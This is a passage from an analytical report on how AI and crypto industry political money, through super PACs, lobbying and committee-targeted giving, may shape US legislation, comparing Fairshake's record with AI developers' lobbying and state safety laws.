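In a letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, proposed a Senate select committee on AI to complement the existing committees. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, asked for details, and Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his and other committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

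Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December and has not stated a position. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel in the House. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their authority.

A select committee would help repeated dealing only if it lasted and had power over bills. Most select committees are temporary and cannot send legislation to the floor. Donors might still value a member's seat on one. When Jeffries made Ro Khanna the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, an advocate told Axios that this "could be a big win for Nvidia" (*Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). A permanent AI committee with power over bills would raise *q* in the example above and make trades easier for both safety groups and developers.

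### How the change will test the committee prediction

If the prediction is right, AI companies' PACs should give more from January 2027 to the new chairs and to members who join the five committees. They should give less to members who lose seats. Researchers can repeat Fouirnaies and Hall's comparison with Democrats who served in both Congresses:

effect of joining = (change in gifts to those who joined) − (change in gifts to those who did not).

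Suppose average gifts from these PACs rise from $4,000 to $7,000 for members who join and from $3,000 to $4,500 for the others. The estimated effect is $3,000 − $1,500 = $1,500. Comparing only the later figures would give $2,500, because the joiners were already receiving $1,000 more.

Researchers should compare Democrats who join the committee with Democrats who don't, because companies will probably court the whole party once it controls Congress. They should also check whether donations to the new members were already rising faster before 2027, since members may raise money to get a seat on the committee. Donations from industries with no business before the committee would show whether a new member had simply become more prominent.

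The new chairs offer another test, because their views on AI are unlikely to change on the day they take over. Cantwell and Whitehouse do not face re-election until 2030, so donors who care only about election results would have little reason to give them more in 2027. Cantwell has refused PAC money in past campaigns, so her test may have to use gifts from executives and lobbyists. Lofgren's district includes part of Silicon Valley, which gives technology donors another reason to support her. The committee prediction implies that she will receive more as chair, but the repeat-giving prediction implies that donors will be wary of investing in a long relationship with her because she is in her late seventies.

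Contributions to Republicans who lose their committee seats can show whether AI companies drop members as quickly as the industries in Powell and Grimmer's study did, or keep funding those who had reliably helped them. House Judiciary may provide few such cases, because 12 of its Republicans are leaving Congress and the rest may all fit into the party's smaller share of seats. Figueroa and Miranda report in *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* that Jim Jordan, the committee's current chairman, will lead the House Republicans, so donors have a separate reason to keep giving to him.

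PACs must report their gifts for the first half of 2027 by 31 July. Those reports will show where the money went, but not whether it changed any bill. Cantwell's six principles are a useful baseline for judging changes because she published them before she controlled the committee. If her bill drops mandatory testing, researchers can look for a dated request from a developer. However, Trump's veto power and the need for Republican votes would also give her reason to compromise.

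## Which predictions depend on what is particular to AI firms

If AI companies' PACs court the new committee chairs in 2027, they will be doing what banks and insurers have done for decades. But AI developers differ from those industries in ways that could change how donors and legislators deal with each other. A few firms dominate the field and disagree openly about safety rules. Some of their founders and staff say they have aims beyond profit. The firms are new to politics, and some of their leaders think the next few years will be decisive. The firms also hold much of the technical evidence legislators need, sell to the government, and have far more money than any campaign spends.

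Like the AI industry, the cryptocurrency industry is young and rich. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, is two years older than Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz is a leading donor to both. But crypto companies have no comparable public split over safety, so neither AI nor that split can explain a pattern that appears in both industries.

### Fairshake's record

Crypto executives set up Fairshake in 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was taking their industry to court. According to Reuters' *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies* (2026), its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies, Coinbase and Ripple. They want lasting rules from a friendlier regulator. Industry strategists told Reuters they look for candidates who already have a chance of winning and can help in Congress. Fairshake's affiliates have names like Defend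 American Jobs, and their advertisements barely mention crypto.

The crypto group Fairshake spent $196 million in the 2024 election cycle. The industry's main target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto interests put more than $40 million into his race, and he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by about 3.5 points, according to the Associated Press's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* (2025). The committee's next chairman, Tim Scott, thanked an industry audience in 2025 for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown". That year Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens usually tied to the dollar.

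Brown's defeat explains less of this than Scott implied. Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, so they would have taken over the committee even if Brown had won. President Trump also supported the industry. The defeat may still have made other Democrats more cautious, which would help explain the GENIUS Act's large bipartisan majority.

The industry wanted the Clarity Act even more. The bill would give most oversight of crypto to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a much smaller regulator than the SEC, and critics say it would stop states from passing tougher laws. The House approved it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). On 15 September 2026, 49 senators voted to take it up, 11 short of the 60 needed. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributes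 the defeat mainly to opposition from Democrats, who thought the bill's ethics clause would still let Trump profit from crypto, and from community banks, which feared that interest on stablecoins would draw away their deposits.

Two of the votes against came from Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, Democrats whom Fairshake had backed, as The Block's *Clarity Act fallout* (2026) points out. Crypto interests had spent $10 million in each of their states in 2024. A donor who pays before a vote risks the recipient voting the other way. Neither senator faces re-election until 2030, so Fairshake could not quickly punish them. It stopped supporting Democrats in Senate races, and within a week of the vote it confirmed that it was spending $30 million against Brown, who was running for Ohio's other seat. This looks like punishment of the whole party, although a super PAC would have been buying advertisements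 in September anyway.

Brown won despite $56.5 million in spending by Fairshake, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Fairshake had more success in Nebraska, where it spent $14.1 million to re-elect Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee. Its support for a committee member fits the committee prediction, but an ally in a contested race would have attracted money whatever his committee. According to NDTV Profit, Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 cycle, about three times Leading the Future's reported total.

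Brown softened his tone during the campaign, saying that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy". This is stronger evidence of deterrence than anything in the AI cases, because a known critic moved towards the industry after it had beaten him. But he still promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd", and he may just have wanted to keep his opponents from using the issue against him.

The industry can still get some of what it wants without Congress. Moreno thinks regulators could achieve 80 per cent of the Clarity Act's aims through rules that a later administration would struggle to undo. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, replies that such rules lack the force of law and are open to lawsuits, according to The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI commission,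 and some other House Democrats hope to revive the bill in 2027 with stronger ethics rules.

Both industries therefore spent heavily before legislators had much experience of dealing with them. They also made an example of a prominent critic and mostly kept their own business out of their advertisements, and neither got the federal law it most wanted through the Senate. Features particular to AI firms cannot explain this pattern, because the two industries share it.

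### Short records and great wealth

The exchange model assumes that each side can judge whether the other keeps its word. When they can't judge this, their relationship should begin with small stakes and grow. Fairshake and Leading the Future instead each started with more than $100 million. One explanation is that a super PAC spends early partly to build a reputation, and a small sum would not frighten anyone.

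Lobbying fits the expected pattern better. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. (The article calls its figures monthly, but they match its total of $5.1 million only if they are quarterly.) The company also hired former congressional aides from both parties and a lobbying firm that advertises relationships built over three decades. A new company can use the trust its lobbyists have already earned, but it may lose that trust if they leave.

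A donor's wealth matters more for threats than for payments. In the simple model, the lowest payment that works depends on what the legislator loses by granting the favour, so a richer donor need not pay more. But a donor to whom $8 million matters little has less reason to back down from a threat to spend it, and can threaten more legislators at once.

The crypto industry has already spent far more on some races than the candidates raised, with mixed results. In Maryland it spent $5.3 million to help Adrian Boafo win a crowded House primary, nearly three times what he raised. In Illinois, Fairshake spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had raised only $500,000 and lent his campaign $175,000, but Ford won his primary. Ford thinks Fairshake targeted him for supporting a state bill that would require crypto companies to register. If he is right, his case is much like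 that of Alex Bores in New York.

### A belief that the decisive years are few

Some arguments against AI regulation depend on urgency. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes companies and officials who treat each month of extra speed as worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. It quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

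In the banking section's example, this belief lowers the continuation factor *d*, because later dealings matter less, and raises *b*, the value of a legislator's help now. Suppose a donor has patience of 0.9 and thinks there is an even chance that the critical period will last into the next election cycle. Its continuation factor is 0.45, the same as the new group's in the farm section, so it can credibly promise only 36 after the vote, less than the 40 the legislator would need in return for the work. If help is worth 400 instead of 80 while the critical period lasts, the most the donor can credibly promise rises to 180, which makes the trade possible despite the short horizon.

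This works only if the high stakes might last beyond the current cycle. A donor who is sure that no later Congress will matter has no reason to pay after the vote. A legislator who knows this can take money in advance and do nothing without losing future payments. Then *d* is zero, and the trade fails whatever the value of *b*. Such a donor should try to change who holds office, or seek laws that later legislators will find hard to repeal, rather than rely on relationships with legislators.

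The AI super PACs' heavy spending in primaries and the push for preemption fit that prediction. But crypto donors also spent heavily on primaries, and Colin McLaren of the Solana Policy Institute, a crypto advocacy group, told Reuters that the aim was clear rules for "the next 100 years". Crypto also has a political deadline, since Trump leaves office in January 2029 and his successor could reverse his regulators' policies. An industry can therefore be in a hurry without believing anything unusual about its technology. Leading the Future kept large reserves and plans to spend again in 2028, which does not suggest that its donors think politics will soon stop mattering.

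### The government as a customer

The exchange model assumes that donors and officials deal with each other only over policy. A company that sells to the government also deals with it through contracts that courts will enforce. An administration can reward or punish such a company by buying more or less from it, even if the company gives no campaign money. Companies with large government contracts should therefore be slower to oppose the administration in public. Defence contractors have been in this position for decades.

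Anthropic is a partial exception. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which the White House wanted and OpenAI and Google supported. In the autumn it clashed with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a post stressing its cooperation with the administration. Government business may have affected the company's tone, but it did not stop the company from disagreeing. A fairer test would compare several developers with larger and smaller contracts.

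Anthropic also offered its Claude products to all three branches of government for $1. The offer makes commercial sense as a way to win later business, but it could also give congressional staff a reason to stay on good terms with a company affected by the bills they are considering.

Crypto is tied to the government in a different way. Reuters estimates that Trump's family earned about $2.3 billion from crypto ventures between mid-2024 and April 2026. These earnings gave the president a personal stake in the industry's success, but later lost the industry the Democratic votes it needed in the Senate.

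### Control of technical evidence

A developer that knows what its AI systems can do can offer legislators information as well as money. In the model, this help lowers *c*, the cost of the legislator's work. If briefings and draft text cut *c* from 40 to 20, the trade requires a continuation factor of only 0.25 instead of 0.5. We should therefore expect companies with valuable information to get a hearing while giving little or nothing to campaigns, as OpenAI did in Brussels.

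Dickinson lists rapid innovation, a knowledge gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. AI has all three. Companies exploiting the knowledge gap might try to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for this in a November 2026 study. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 federal notices about AI, removed short comments and mass mailings, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

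The citation patterns were the opposite of what the theory of information overload predicts. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, which suggests that firms leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

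Tran and colleagues also expected companies to cite their own work more than other groups did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public-health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do: 40 per cent of the research universities cited was their own, against 16 per cent for businesses. About 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations.

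The study is good evidence that companies do not overwhelm federal agencies with citations, but much weaker evidence that they lack an information advantage. A company can also use evidence by keeping it private, and an unpublished safety test will not show up in a count of citations. The study also did not measure what the citations were for or whether officials acted on them, and few of the notices had yet led to binding rules.

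Companies in other industries, such as tobacco, have also known more about their products than regulators did. Tran and colleagues cite research showing that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. AI disclosure laws may allow a better test than counting citations. As California's SB 53 and similar laws make developers publish more about their safety practices, legislators should need to rely less on developers for information, and developers that used private knowledge to get access to legislators may give more to campaigns.

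### Developers that disagree about their own regulation

Training a leading AI model is expensive, but running it for one more customer costs little. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that these costs push the market for the most capable models towards one or a few producers. A small group of firms should find it easy to lobby together, because each keeps a large share of any benefit. Fairshake's main donors did so, but the AI developers did not, because they wanted different rules from one another.

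Banks, securities firms and insurers also fought each other, and each member of the House Banking Committee ended up funded mainly by one of the three. The side-taking prediction therefore applies to AI unchanged. But banks and insurers were separate industries, each trying to enter or protect a market, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and disagreed about rules that would bind them both.

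The disagreement between AI firms matters most for threats to spend against legislators. No rival crypto network came to Brown's defence in 2024. In contrast, Public First, whose non-profit arm Anthropic funds, spent more for Bores than Leading the Future's affiliate spent against him. A legislator who offends one part of the AI industry can therefore hope for help from another, but that may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the same bills in Illinois and California in 2026, and if they come to agree on federal law as well, a legislator who wants stricter rules could face opposition from both.

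The exchange model also assumes that donors pay only for what benefits them commercially. Founders who care about safety for its own sake may pay for a law that costs their company money, and may support a candidate who would have voted the same way without their support. Their giving should look more like an ideological group's, with a focus on close races and less attention to committee seats. Unions and environmental groups have always had aims of this kind, but they do not usually run the companies they want regulated.

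Employees can also affect political donations. Leading the Future seems to have lost Greg Brockman's second gift because OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. The model treats a donor as a single decision-maker, but a company that depends on scarce researchers has to weigh the risk that a contribution will drive them away. This may be the effect most particular to AI firms, though the evidence so far is one case.

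### Whether leading developers want to burden smaller rivals

Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Economists have taken the idea of regulatory capture seriously for decades. George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, often by keeping out competitors.

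Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 how a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.05 per cent for one with sales of $10 billion. The larger company gains if the customers it wins because of the law bring in more than $5 million a year in profit.

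Bruce Yandle added a political explanation in the same year. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could help the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. In Sacks's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger.

This works only if the law applies to the smaller rivals, and the state laws now in force or about to take effect mostly do not.

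| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's final RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Exempt from the main duties |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Covered if it has spent that much |
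| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Covered above both thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with added duties for those with systemic risk | Covered |

SB 53 and SB 315 do not fit the simplest version of the claim, in which big developers back safety laws to crush start-ups. Anthropic supported both laws, and OpenAI supported SB 315. Each law imposes costs on the developers that supported it and spares small competitors, which lowers those competitors' relative costs. Anthropic had also complained that an earlier version of the RAISE Act posed a risk to smaller companies.

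Computing thresholds protect new rivals less than revenue thresholds do. A well-funded company with no sales escapes the state laws but would fall under the FRONTIER Act. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among weaker models, so a leading developer has most reason to fear the few rivals that can afford to train a frontier model. If leading developers pressed Congress to keep the computing test and reject a revenue exemption, Sacks's charge would become more plausible.

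An attempt to raise the costs of equally large rivals is harder to rule out. A law that requires developers to publish a safety plan and pay outside testers adds little cost for a developer that already does both, but more for a competitor that does neither. Anthropic had published a safety plan before it supported SB 53. But in 2024 it accepted shared liability for catastrophes, which could have cost it as much as any other developer. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing each developer's position on a proposed duty with what that duty would cost it. If Anthropic consistently favoured duties it already met and resisted the rest, commercial advantage would explain its behaviour better than concern for safety.

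Stigler's broader theory still holds, because an industry can also benefit from weak rules. Part of the reason is that the theory is hard to disprove, since almost any law benefits some part of an industry. Yandle's more specific account fits the Clarity Act better than it fits AI. Senators objected on ethical grounds to a president profiting from crypto, while community banks wanted to stop a competitor from paying interest on deposits. Both groups wanted the bill to fail, although nothing suggests they coordinated.

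### Which predictions carry over

| Prediction | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company PACs give more to members who join the committee that controls their issue | General | Many industries do this, and the AI test begins in 2027 |
| Repeat giving rises with committee service and falls as a member becomes likely to leave | General | Depends on the legislator's career, not the donor's industry |
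| Where donors compete, long-serving members are funded mainly by one side | General | Banks, insurers and securities firms showed the pattern |
| New donors spend large sums before any vote | Altered by a shared feature | Crypto also had a short record |
| Threats can reach many legislators at once | Altered by a shared feature | Crypto also had money that dwarfed campaign budgets |
| Donors in a hurry try to change who holds office and seek laws that are hard to reverse | Altered by a shared feature | Crypto has a political deadline, while AI leaders' urgency comes from the technology |
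| Companies get access with little campaign money | Altered by a shared feature | Tobacco companies also held evidence that regulators needed |
| Companies with large government contracts avoid public fights with the administration | Altered by a shared feature | Defence contractors have the same incentive, and Anthropic is a partial exception |
| A legislator attacked by one part of the industry gets money from another part that wants stricter rules for itself | Particular to AI in this comparison | Crypto has no similar split, and the AI split may close |
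| Founders' aims and staff objections redirect or stop political money | Possibly particular to AI | Ideological groups share the aims, but the evidence on staff is one cancelled gift |
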